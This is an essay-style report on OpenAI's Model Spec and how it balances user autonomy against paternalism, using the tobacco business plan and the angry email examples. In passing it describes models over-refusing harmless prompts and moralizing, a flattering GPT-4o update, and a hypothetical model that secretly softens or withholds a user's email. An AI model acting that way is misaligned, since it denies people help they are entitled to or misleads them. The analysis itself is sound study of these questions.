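# User autonomy, paternalism and "treating adults like adults" in OpenAI's behavior policies

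## The documents and the ideas needed to read them

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes how it intends its AI models to behave. Part of it concerns requests that may not be good for the user who makes them. For example, a user may ask for praise their work does not deserve, help with an email they will regret, or company every night. OpenAI can train the model to comply, comply with a warning, or refuse. In choosing among these, OpenAI takes a position on who decides what is good for the user.

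Since the first draft of its behavior policies in 2024, OpenAI has mostly left decisions to the user. It tells its models to assume good intentions and avoid moral lectures, and in 2025 it added a principle of treating adult users like adults. It has also written exceptions, chiefly for suicide, delusion and emotional reliance on the model, and separate rules for teenagers. Philosophers have long argued over the two questions behind these policies: when someone may override another person's choice for that person's own good, and what a person's good consists of.

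### What the Model Spec is

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 25 March of that year, gives the fullest explanation of the Model Spec's purpose. OpenAI writes that the primary audience is human and consists of the employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers who need to understand and debate the intended behavior. This may surprise a first-time reader, because after an overview for people, nearly all of the text is direct instructions to the model. When OpenAI announced the first draft in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), it also planned to use the document in training, by giving it to the researchers and trainers who carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behavior.

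The Spec is good evidence of what OpenAI wants but much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT does. OpenAI usually tries to write it zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and has acknowledged in successive versions that the models on the market do not yet fully match it. The March 2026 post gives several reasons. Training may lag behind a revision to the Spec, or may accidentally teach something contrary to it. No training process covers every situation that hundreds of millions of users produce. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI released a set of test scenarios with the post and reported that compliance had improved from model to model, though a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer policies.

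The Spec also covers only the model, not usage policies, monitoring, memory or other product features. Some of the decisions that matter most to adult users, such as how OpenAI works out who is an adult, fall under those policies and features instead.

### Three goals and five levels of authority

In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) names three goals: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent its models from causing serious harm "to users or others", and to keep its license to operate by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. The March 2026 post repeats all three. Alongside the first goal, OpenAI describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible.

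These are goals for the company, and OpenAI does not want the model to pursue them on its own initiative. The first draft listed "benefit humanity" among its objectives. By March 2026 OpenAI was explicit that benefiting humanity is the company's aim and that the model should follow instructions, even where some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI reasons that training a model to obey or disobey according to the company's idea of the social good would make the company judge morality on a very broad scale. The version of 12 February 2025 applies the same restraint to the good of a single user (OpenAI, 2025). The model should consider a user's long-term goals but never pursue goals that the user has neither stated nor implied. If a user is having trouble with a peer, for example, the model can suggest ways to approach the peer but must not message the peer itself.

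When instructions conflict, the model consults what OpenAI calls the chain of command, an ordering of whose instructions prevail. As of October 2025 it had five levels, from highest to lowest:

- Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies. No system message, developer or user can override them.
- System rules come from OpenAI, either in the Spec or in a system message, which is text that OpenAI adds to a conversation. OpenAI can vary them by product or by the user's age.
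- Developer instructions come from the people and businesses that build applications on OpenAI's models.
- User instructions come from the person using the product.
- Guidelines are the weakest rules in the Spec, and context alone can displace them.

Every section of the Spec also has a level, so many of its rules are defaults that the model follows unless someone entitled to change them asks for something else. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, such as truthfulness, but a hint is enough to override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

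The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then discards any that conflicts with the letter or intent of a higher-level instruction, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. Quoted text and tool outputs, such as web pages, have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some.

OpenAI gives two simple cases in which a user's request conflicts with a rule. A request to be roasted generally overrides the Spec's policy against abuse, but a request for help making a bomb does not override a hard safety rule. An older example, which OpenAI used in 2024 and again in February 2025, is more relevant to autonomy. A developer has set the model up as a math tutor that gives hints but no solutions, and a ninth-grade student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The model keeps giving hints, because the developer's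 judgment about how the student should learn overrides the student's request. The chain of command determines who makes that judgment, but not what is good for the student. Developers have wide latitude to be stricter than OpenAI, which trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market.

OpenAI says it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". The phrase appears in both the February and the October 2025 versions. Paternalism in this loose sense means giving people settings they cannot change.

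### Versions of the Spec

OpenAI has revised the document often, so quotations from it need dates. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the changes from September 2025 to August 2026, and the company announced the larger revisions in separate posts.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First draft, in three parts: objectives, rules and default behaviors |
| 12 February 2025 | Sets out four levels of authority (platform, developer, user, guideline); adds a commitment to intellectual freedom |
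| 12 September 2025 | Renames the top level "root" and ranks it above "system", which makes five levels; adds principles for models that take actions in the world |
| 27 October 2025 | Extends the self-harm section to delusions and mania; adds a root-level section on users' real-world ties |
| 18 December 2025 | Adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clarifies which relational interactions suit teenagers; clarifies how to handle false premises |
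| 29 October 2026 | Reorganizes the guidance around five values; adds sections on context and human agency; drops most rules on style |

The February 2025 revision leaned toward freedom for users. The next additions concerning users' own welfare, in October and December 2025, were protective.

The five values of the latest version are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of 29 October 2026, that more capable models will meet situations their instructions do not address, and need some grasp of people's intentions and values to judge them well. According to Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means that the model should leave people better able to make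 sense of things, decide and act on their own. Under care, the model should consider the situation of anyone its work affects, respect social and professional norms, and produce work that people can trust. A reader would look first for concern about users' welfare under harm minimization and care, and for deference to users under intent and agency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

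It is debatable how much the new arrangement changes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts line by line and judges them similar in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Two notable changes in that comparison are that the stated purpose of root rules now puts less weight on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law, and that the rule about controlling side effects has moved down from root to user level. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new worked examples have answers nobody would dispute, so they teach little about difficult cases. If so, they offer little guidance for cases where a user's request conflicts with the user's own good.

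### Paternalism and moralism

Philosophers use "paternalism" more strictly than OpenAI does. Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the subject, gives three conditions. One person acts paternalistically toward another by doing or omitting something if

1. the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
2. the first person does it without the other's consent, and
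3. the first person does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

If a user has told a chatbot to stop helping with work after midnight, a refusal at half past twelve fails the condition that the user has not consented. A refusal that OpenAI builds in purely to avoid a lawsuit fails the third condition, even if it benefits the user. The first condition is difficult to apply to chatbots. When a model declines to write a letter, the user can still write it alone or open a rival product, so it is hard to say that the refusal has restricted anyone's liberty.

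Seana Shiffrin's account in "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000) covers such refusals more easily. For Shiffrin, paternalism is essentially one person substituting their own judgment or agency for another's, on a matter properly within the other's control, because they think their own superior. It requires neither interference nor a benevolent motive. On this account, someone who refuses to help a friend put up shelves because the friend relies too much on other people acts paternalistically, even though the friend is still free to do the job alone. Shiffrin objects to the disrespect this shows toward a person capable of running their own life.

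One objection is that nobody owes a friend an afternoon of carpentry, and people who decline to join in a foolish plan may only be deciding how to spend their own time. Shiffrin's account allows for this, since a person who stays home to rest isn't substituting their judgment for the friend's. But a chatbot has no time of its own to protect. If it is a tool, as OpenAI wrote in 2025, then only OpenAI has a stake of its own in the refusal, and a refusal based on doubts about the user's judgment looks more like paternalism than the friend's does. This matters for the October 2025 version of the chain of command, in which OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. On Shiffrin's account, inaction may not be neutral, even though it seems so to someone who counts only interference as paternalism.

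Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) further distinguishes soft from hard paternalism, which readers need to understand the Spec's exceptions. Soft paternalism permits intervening only when a choice is not adequately informed, voluntary or competent, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism permits overriding a choice that meets all those standards. The usual illustration, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is a man about to cross a bridge he does not know is unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill thought that seizing him takes nothing he values, because he does not want to fall into the river. A soft paternalist agrees, but lets him go if he turns out to know about the danger and wants to cross anyway. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism and accepted soft paternalism, though he doubted that the soft kind should be called paternalism.

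The test is hard to apply in a chat. OpenAI concedes in its March 2026 post that the model rarely has full information about a user's situation or intent. Only the user's messages and whatever the system passes along can indicate whether the user is drunk, fifteen years old or in a manic episode. A clarifying question or a short warning is about the closest a chatbot can come to holding someone back at the bridge while checking what they know.

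Moralism is different from both kinds of paternalism. A moralist restricts conduct because it is wrong, whether or not it harms anyone. Feinberg devoted a separate volume to the topic, *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988). Suppose a user asks for a schedule of bets for the football season. A paternalist would refuse because the user is likely to lose their savings, and a moralist would refuse because gambling is a vice. If the money belonged to the user's employer, harm to the employer would be a third reason to refuse. Moralizing means adding moral judgment, or demands for justification, that the user did not ask for. A model can moralize while fully complying with a request, and OpenAI has rules against that, as the case of a tobacco business plan illustrates.

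### Theories of well-being

Anyone who says that a refusal serves a user's good needs some idea of what that good is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted the main answers into three families, and most later writers have kept the division. An example helps to tell them apart. A user comes home from a bad day at work and asks ChatGPT for a resignation letter.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. For them, the question about the letter is whether the user will feel better or worse without the job. A long-standing objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), an imagined device that would give a person any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels to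 them.

On the preference-satisfaction view, a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are fulfilled. The simplest form counts actual preferences, so if a user wants to resign, resigning is to that extent good for them. But people often want things out of ignorance or temper, so many defenders of the view count informed preferences instead, meaning what the person would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. This reflective preference may differ from the user's stated wish, which is what they explicitly ask for in the conversation. The user who wants to resign may prefer to keep the job after checking their bank balance and sleeping on it. However, someone then has to estimate what the user would want if they knew the facts and had thought it over, and a helper who is confident of the estimate can override nearly any request while claiming to serve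 the user's own preferences. OpenAI discussed this danger in a passage on reflection in the October 2026 version, which this report examines later in a case about an angry email.

On the objective-list view, some things, such as friendship, knowledge or achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. If the job gives the user close friends and work they do well, the user loses something by leaving, even if they never regret it. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Objective-list theorists have since used this example to support their view, because the man's wishes are all fulfilled and yet his life seems to lack a great deal. Their opponents ask who decides what belongs on the list, and why a person should accept that something is good for them if they don't care about it.

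A theory of well-being does not by itself determine when paternalism is permissible. Someone who holds an objective-list theory may still think that adults have a right to choose badly. Someone who accepts the preference-satisfaction view may still take away a drunk friend's car keys, because the friend wants to be alive tomorrow more than to drive tonight. So if OpenAI tells its models to do as users ask, it may think that well-being consists in getting what one wants, that a chatbot is in no position to know better, or that the decision belongs to the user in any case.

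### Harm to self and harm to others

OpenAI tends to mention harm to the user and harm to other people together, and its second goal covers both. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec gives a request for self-harm instructions and a request for advice that would help with a violent act as examples of harmful instructions, and treats them as the same kind of conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the February 2025 version, puts no idea off limits so long as the model does not cause significant harm "to the user or others", and gives terrorism as its only example.

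The rules that help determine whether OpenAI equates a person's good with what they want are welfare exceptions, where concern for the user's own good prevails over the user's stated wish and nobody else's safety explains the result. A ban on helping people build bombs doesn't help settle the question, because people who disagree about the answer would all support the ban. A company that held a pure preference-satisfaction view would forbid such help because the victims of a bomb have preferences too. Hedonists and objective-list theorists would also forbid it, and so would Mill, who opposed paternalism but accepted that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others.

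Few real requests affect only the user or only other people. An angry email affects its recipient, and a suicide affects the person's family. A tobacco company harms its customers, but they have chosen to smoke. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it restricts one group to protect another from its own choices, as a ban on making cigarettes does. In mixed cases, the reason OpenAI gives for a rule is often a better guide to whether the rule is paternalistic than whom it protects.

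Even a rule that protects only the user may be weak evidence. If it applies to people who are deluded or misinformed, it is soft paternalism, which someone who holds the informed version of the preference-satisfaction view can easily accept. Rules for teenagers are also a special case. Mill exempted children from his argument, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) justifies separate principles for teenagers by saying that their developmental needs differ from those of adults. The clearest test is a rule that overrides a competent, informed adult on a matter that mainly concerns that adult. The third goal makes even this kind of rule hard to interpret, because a user who comes to harm may sue, and a rule written to protect OpenAI from the lawsuit can have the same wording as one written out of concern for the user.

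## A tobacco business plan: helping without moral comment

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives a good and a bad answer to a user who asks for help with a business plan for a new tobacco company. The good answer mentions that the industry is competitive and heavily regulated, then sets out the plan. The bad one opens with ethical questions that the user ought to consider first. OpenAI objects that this makes the user justify the company before getting any help.

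OpenAI presents the example as a case of giving "helpful context without imposing a subjective moral judgment". So the model may still report facts with moral weight. A competent plan for a cigarette maker has to address advertising bans, health warnings, special taxes and lawsuits by sick smokers, all of which exist because the product kills people. The model can include all of these as long as it does not ask the user to defend the project.

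The example tests paternalism only indirectly. Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone for their own good, but the ethical questions in the bad answer are about smokers, not the founder. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year. A model that raised this unasked would be moralizing, and a refusal to write the plan might be meant to protect the company's customers. OpenAI's verdict is therefore good evidence of how much moral supervision it wants adults to face in lawful projects, but weak evidence of whether it thinks people are better off when they get what they want.

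### Positive intent and the rule against refusing

The tobacco example comes from a section headed "Assume best intentions", which was a root-level rule in October 2025. When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the model to assume that the user means well and has goals like those of an average, reasonable person. The model should therefore interpret requests helpfully and respectfully, and avoid asking trivial questions. OpenAI also includes an assumption about what users value, which matters more in the angry email example. These assumptions only fill gaps, and instructions from higher in the chain of command override them.

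OpenAI tells the model to assume positive intent, and draws from this a much stronger rule that the model should never refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it to. The model therefore needs a specific prohibition before it can decline to help a tobacco company, and OpenAI has not prohibited help with lawful tobacco businesses. If the model judged each project on its merits, it would instead need a reason to help. Another root-level rule forbids the model to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. Asking a founder for an ethical justification is far milder than either, but it does make help depend on moral approval.

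In a second example from the same section, a user types only "legal insider trading". The good answer explains that company insiders may lawfully trade their own firm's shares if they follow the securities regulator's rules. The bad answer apologizes and calls insider trading illegal and unethical, which scolds the user and misses the word "legal". *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) studied this kind of mistake using 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Some models refused many of them.

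OpenAI connects its rule against refusals with intellectual freedom, which it describes as the freedom to have, hear and discuss ideas. It tells the model not to avoid topics in ways that could, at scale, shut some viewpoints out of public life. The concern about scale makes sense because a chatbot's refusal can apply to hundreds of millions of users at once, while a reader whose librarian won't discuss a subject can find another librarian.

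However, the principle fits a user who wants the best case against smoking bans, and is exploring an idea, better than one who wants a business plan for a cigarette factory, and is trying to do something. OpenAI does not separate the two. In its March 2026 essay, it reprints the tobacco example to illustrate both intellectual freedom and a nonjudgmental attitude, and so treats the freedom to discuss ideas as also entitling users to help with lawful projects.

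### Where good intent stops counting

OpenAI's clearest contrast is between two requests about shoplifting. The model should give a list of methods, without detailed instructions, to a shop owner who asks what to look out for, but refuse a user who asks how to get away with shoplifting. Much of the information is the same, and OpenAI concedes that a thief could pose as a shop owner. It accepts this risk because a model that withheld everything with a conceivable bad use would be impractical. It regards the thief's deception as human misuse, for which it may act against the account under its usage policies. The model thus assumes good intent when a request has a decent interpretation, unless the user has stated a bad purpose. That assumption is riskier when the user is the person in danger, and a lawsuit discussed alongside the cases of suicide and delusion challenges it.

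A user's good intent is sometimes not enough for the model to help as asked. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants an insurance claim approved faster asks how to copy a doctor's signature. The goal is legitimate, but the method is forgery, so the model should decline and suggest other routes, such as an appeal, a patient advocate or the hospital's billing department. OpenAI also counts a refusal without alternatives as a violation.

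Cigarettes do far more damage than shoplifting, so the amount of harm cannot explain why OpenAI helps the tobacco founder and refuses the thief. Consent explains part of the difference, since adult smokers choose to buy cigarettes, while shopkeepers have not agreed to lose their stock. The law probably matters more. In October 2025 OpenAI barred detailed steps for activities that are illicit or "could harm people or property". OpenAI evidently does not apply the second phrase to cigarette factories, though a literal reading might include them.

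The law is a reasonable guide for a company that does not want to make such decisions itself, because legislatures have an authority over these questions that no company has. The argument from consent is weaker than it first appears, because nearly nine in ten American adults who smoke daily first tried a cigarette by age 18, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Mill was also less sure about sellers than about buyers. In *On Liberty*, he thought society must tolerate gambling, but he declined to decide whether a person should be free to run a gambling house for profit.

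### The case for weak defaults

The rule against refusing determines whether the founder gets a plan. Defaults govern much of how the plan reads, including its tone and format. OpenAI sets these defaults at the guideline level, which it prefers because it wants to avoid being paternalistic. If the founder mentions ten years in the industry and a lawyer who handles licensing, the model can drop its basic explanations of licensing without the founder having to argue for this or find a setting. A founder who wants the model to challenge the ethics of the project can ask it to.

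OpenAI also explains why it writes defaults. Someone who asks for code may want a commented walkthrough or only the code. The model could in theory work out which is better from general principles, but OpenAI considers that impractical and fears it would make the model's behavior harder to predict. With a published default, people know what behavior they are changing when they ask for something different.

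OpenAI requires an explicit instruction to change the model's truthfulness or objectivity. It argues in the March 2026 essay that this lets the user see that the model's factual stance has shifted. For example, the model should not play down the risks of smoking just because its tone is casual. OpenAI also promises that personalization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will never override a principle above the guideline level.

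Even weak defaults give OpenAI influence over users. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argued in "Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron" (2003) that people tend to keep the default they are given, so whoever sets it steers them even when they are free to choose something else. Most founders will never tell ChatGPT how much moral comment they want, so in practice OpenAI decides for them. OpenAI says it picks defaults that it believes are helpful in many cases. That is a judgment about what is good for users, though they can easily reverse it.

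### How the wording changed

Both halves of the tobacco rule go back to the first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces that draft's list of default behaviors, which includes "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

The first of these became stronger. It was a default in 2024, and by October 2025 it was a root-level rule.

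OpenAI later replaced the 2024 draft's rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The draft illustrated the rule with a user who insists that the Earth is flat. The model states the scientific consensus once, and when the user rejects it, answers that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. By October 2025 the corresponding sections were headed "Seek the truth together" and "Don't have an agenda". Under these, the model can openly disagree with a user but should not steer them toward its own goals. This gives the model more room to correct factual errors than the 2024 wording did, but no more room to moralize.

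OpenAI was still using the heading "Assume best intentions" and the tobacco example in March 2026. Both predate the reorganization of 29 October 2026, so neither should be quoted as current wording. Several related ideas carried over. Mowshowitz finds the red-line principles unchanged, and guidelines are still weak defaults. OpenAI still warns against paternalism, which it now describes as a risk when a model privately decides what someone "really" wants. According to Newsroom America, the model should still approach questions objectively. Users can ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one just because it guesses they would like to hear it.

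Other changes could affect whether the model comments on morality. OpenAI cut back sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, and Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI treated these as matters of style. OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms. The value of care could give the model a reason to mention smokers, since its work affects them. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and describes it as helping people pursue what matters to them. This suggests the model should write the tobacco founder's plan.

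### OpenAI's reason for not judging

In the March 2026 essay, OpenAI says it is reluctant to judge morality for everyone because it respects human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It also argues that more intelligent models would not remove the need for detailed rules on moral questions. A capable model can often do mathematics without such rules because success can be tested objectively, but people disagree about the answers to moral questions, and intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would decide for itself what to refuse, and the public would have no written boundary to debate.

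This is an argument about authority. Someone can accept it while believing that tobacco companies are wicked, or that the founder will regret starting one. It is also a stronger argument against refusing than against commenting, because a model that writes the whole plan and adds one sentence about smokers has done what the user asked. To rule out that sentence, OpenAI needs a further premise. It might say that the same sentence, attached to millions of answers, would spread one company's morality almost as effectively as refusals would, or that a competent adult who asked for a plan should not have to read moral comment to get it.

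In 2024 Mowshowitz suggested a different order of priorities, in which the model would assist developers and users as long as this benefited humanity, or at least did not harm it, and did not reflect poorly on OpenAI. A model trained that way would have to weigh the expected deaths from the new tobacco company before helping with its business plan. It might well reach a better result on tobacco, but it would have to make the same kind of judgment about casinos, arms makers, slaughterhouses and abortion clinics, and its users disagree bitterly about some of these.

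### Whether silence takes a side

A critic can answer that silence on ethics is itself a moral stance. A model that drafts the cigarette plan in the tone it would use for a bakery treats the two businesses as equally acceptable. It also does part of the work, and a human consultant in the same position could not escape responsibility by keeping quiet about lung cancer. OpenAI does judge some projects, since it has the model refuse the shoplifter, so users may reasonably take silence about tobacco as approval. OpenAI's own worry about scale also applies. If hundreds of millions of people get help with harmful but lawful projects and never meet an objection, their sense of what is normal may change.

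Much of this is correct. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect and gave up the second as impracticable. A chatbot that helps with every lawful business will help some tobacco companies get started, whatever its maker intends. OpenAI can still say that the chatbot withholds moral comment because offering it is outside its role, and that this implies no view about cigarettes. A librarian who finds a reader a book on cigarette marketing does not endorse smoking, because nobody expects librarians to vet their readers' plans. A reader who wants the librarian's opinion can ask for it. The founder would also learn nothing new from a lecture, since anyone who starts a tobacco company knows that smoking kills.

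This reply defends the moral position that adults answer for their lawful projects to the law and to other people, not to the tools they use. OpenAI has to argue for that position and cannot claim to be morally neutral. The argument is persuasive against moralizing, but less so when silence would leave the user unaware of something important. For example, a founder who plans to sell sweet-flavored vapes may not realize how many of the buyers will be teenagers.

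A reader who commented on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* thought that presenting "both sides" in such cases was too crude, and wanted the model to separate empirical claims from value judgments and point out where values conflict. Under that approach, the model would tell the vape seller which people buy flavored products and at what age they start, and leave the judgment to the seller. OpenAI already appears to permit this, since it allows the model to add helpful context.

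### What people prefer and what the models do

*Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an OpenAI survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked several possible answers to prompts on contested subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Spec. It concluded that participants largely agreed with the Spec, and it revised some passages where they did not.

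OpenAI declined to act immediately on two of the disagreements, and in both, participants wanted fewer restrictions. One concerned erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said it supported in principle but was not ready to offer. The other concerned political content tailored to particular people or groups, where OpenAI preferred caution.

In one example, the October 2025 Spec applies that caution even to a 41-year-old father of two who asks the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate he is considering. The model may give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him. This limit is meant to protect other people. OpenAI explains that without it, anyone could get around the ban by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

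The survey modestly supports OpenAI's defaults. A thousand people cannot represent a user base of hundreds of millions, and ranking sample answers shows what people like to read, not whether more moral comment would be better for them or for the people affected by their projects.

OpenAI published the Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios for testing its own models, with the March 2026 essay. It tried to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of representative examples, and it charts compliance by section. This design is good for finding rules that a model has misunderstood, but it is less suited to measuring how often ChatGPT lectures people, because a model could pass a scenario about tobacco and still moralize to someone who asks about opening a casino.

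*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, tested whether models follow the behavior their own developers describe. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's document, and Anthropic's claude-3-7-sonnet averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's. The documents set different rules, so the gap between the scores means little.

OpenAI's models tended to do better on avoiding judgmental refusals and presenting varied political opinions, while gpt-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation and on advice in regulated fields. The researchers suggest that the commitment to intellectual freedom in the February 2025 Spec may explain the better scores. If they are right, OpenAI taught its models to withhold judgment more successfully than it taught them some of the limits. Both models are now old, and the audit describes how they behaved in 2025.

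In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, a model for everyday use in ChatGPT, and said it would give fewer unnecessary refusals and caveats and fewer defensive or moralizing openings. By OpenAI's own account, then, earlier models were still lecturing users long after it first drafted guidance for them to assume good intent.

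## An angry email: warning the user, then deferring

In the Model Spec of 29 October 2026, OpenAI uses an angry email as its example of a request that a user might regret on reflection. Someone who asks ChatGPT late at night to help tell their manager off may have thought about it for only a few minutes, while the founder of a tobacco company has probably thought about the plan for months. The email request is lawful, the user is an ordinary adult, and the person most likely to suffer is the user, so the example tests OpenAI's view of a person's own good more directly than the tobacco plan does.

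In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider both what the user appears to want now and how they might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. The model can then raise these points and help the user reflect, but it must not treat the decision it predicts as one the user has already made. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the model should warn people they are being idiots and then let them be idiots.

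### The procedure step by step

Suppose a user has connected ChatGPT to their email account and types, "Tell my manager I'm done covering for her and she can write Friday's report herself."

The model first works out what the user wants right now. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article that compares the August and October texts, reports that OpenAI describes following instructions as understanding who is trying to achieve what, not just reading the words literally. This user probably wants a short message in their own voice that ends the arrangement, but whether they want the model to send it or only draft it is less clear. When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the model to cover the likely readings if it can, so the model might write the message and ask before sending it.

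Next, the model considers what this user might think with more facts or more time. Perhaps they mentioned last week that the manager will decide on their promotion in two weeks. But if they have already accepted a job elsewhere, they may have nothing to regret.

OpenAI limits the evidence the model can use for this. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new memory and context rules, the model should not use information merely because it has it. It should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred, and should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. Preferences inferred from context can never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. So the model can bring up the promotion, but it cannot conclude from a year of polite emails that the user does not really want to send this one.

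The model then raises the point, and one sentence about the promotion would be enough. OpenAI writes that the model "can" do this "when appropriate", so it may also say nothing. Mowshowitz describes a firmer rule elsewhere in the document, under which the model should check with people if it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection. In either case the model should be brief, because OpenAI also forbids turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

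If the user still wants to send the email, the model sends it. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI doesn't specify a level of predicted regret at which the model may refuse.

Mill reached a similar rule in *On Liberty*. After his example of the unsafe bridge, he adds that when the danger is uncertain, other people should only warn the person, not hold them back. He makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too agitated to reflect properly. A furious user might fall under the last exception, and a soft paternalist could then justify holding the email until morning. OpenAI makes no such exception, even though its example is about anger, so its rule is more deferential than Mill's on this point. One reason to defer more than Mill does is that a chatbot can easily mistake firmness for rage, since a harsh email may be the product of weeks of thought.

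### Literal obedience and private judgment

OpenAI rejects two kinds of model. One follows instructions only literally, and would send the email without mentioning the promotion. The other aims for immediate approval, the fault behind the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025. OpenAI objects that both fail to use their abilities where users most need them, in situations the users did not fully anticipate. This is a complaint about poor service, like that of a secretary who books a taxi without mentioning that the meeting has moved, and it does not require the model to know what is good for anyone.

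The other kind of model "privately decides" what someone really wants. It might soften the email without telling the user, or save it as a draft so that they forget about it. OpenAI says this undermines human agency because the model substitutes its own judgment for the person's. That is close to Shiffrin's account of paternalism, in which the wrong lies in that substitution. By that account, a secretly softened email is paternalistic even though the user could have written their own. The secrecy makes it worse because the user doesn't know there is anything to answer, whereas they could have responded to a warning, perhaps by explaining that the manager is leaving in March.

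OpenAI also has a broader reason to want deference, since a model that learned to overrule people for their own good in small matters might do the same in large ones. In the same sentence, OpenAI rejects a model that privately decides what future society should choose, and it extends the approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. 日本時事新聞 describes a new root-level rule that the model must accept monitoring, correction and shutdown because its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. OpenAI could therefore want the model to defer about the email even if it believed that the model usually knew better, which makes deference weaker evidence that the policy rests on any particular theory of well-being.

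One argument for distinguishing between predicting a person's decision and making it for them is that it matters who decides, even when the outcome is the same. After the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863, Abraham Lincoln wrote a bitter letter to General George Meade, then filed it unsent. If a secretary had foreseen this and hidden the letter, Meade would still have been spared, but Lincoln would not have made the choice.

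Predictions of this kind are also unreliable because they depend on which facts the model assumes the user would learn and how long it assumes they would think. Someone might regret the email the next morning but be glad months later that they sent it. Critics of informed-preference theories raise the same difficulty. And if the model withholds the email because of its prediction, the user may never get the chance to prove that prediction wrong.

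A good argument for holding the email back is that it can still go out tomorrow, whereas a sent email can't reliably be recalled. A user who hasn't thought the matter through hasn't made a reflective decision to send it either, so sending it also treats an open question as settled. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it allows the model to interrupt with a question. But delay can also do harm, for example when a complaint has a deadline, and a model that held back whatever it expected people to regret would control their correspondence.

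### "Best interests" in the 2025 version

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) compares the model to a conscientious employee. Such an employee may politely object to a request that breaks an established principle or seems, from the context, to go against the user's "best interests", but must still respect the user's final decisions. That February, OpenAI had likened its models to a high-integrity human assistant who helps people make "their own best decisions".

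The angry email is handled almost the same way in 2025 and 2026, with the user getting a warning before the email is sent. The reason for the warning differs, though, along the lines of a distinction in medical ethics. When a patient cannot speak, relatives and doctors can consider what would be best for the patient (the best-interests standard) or what this patient would have chosen (substituted judgment). The 2025 wording resembles the best-interests standard, and the 2026 passage is closer to substituted judgment.

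The 2025 wording does not define a person's interests, so a model could object that the email would damage the user's career even if the user would never come to care about that. Under the 2026 passage, a model that objects has to expect that the user might come to agree after learning more or thinking longer. If the user would write the same email after a week's thought, the passage gives the model no reason to object. OpenAI has good reason to stop at a warning in both versions, because a chatbot's user can decide for themselves, unlike the unconscious patients for whom doctors need these standards.

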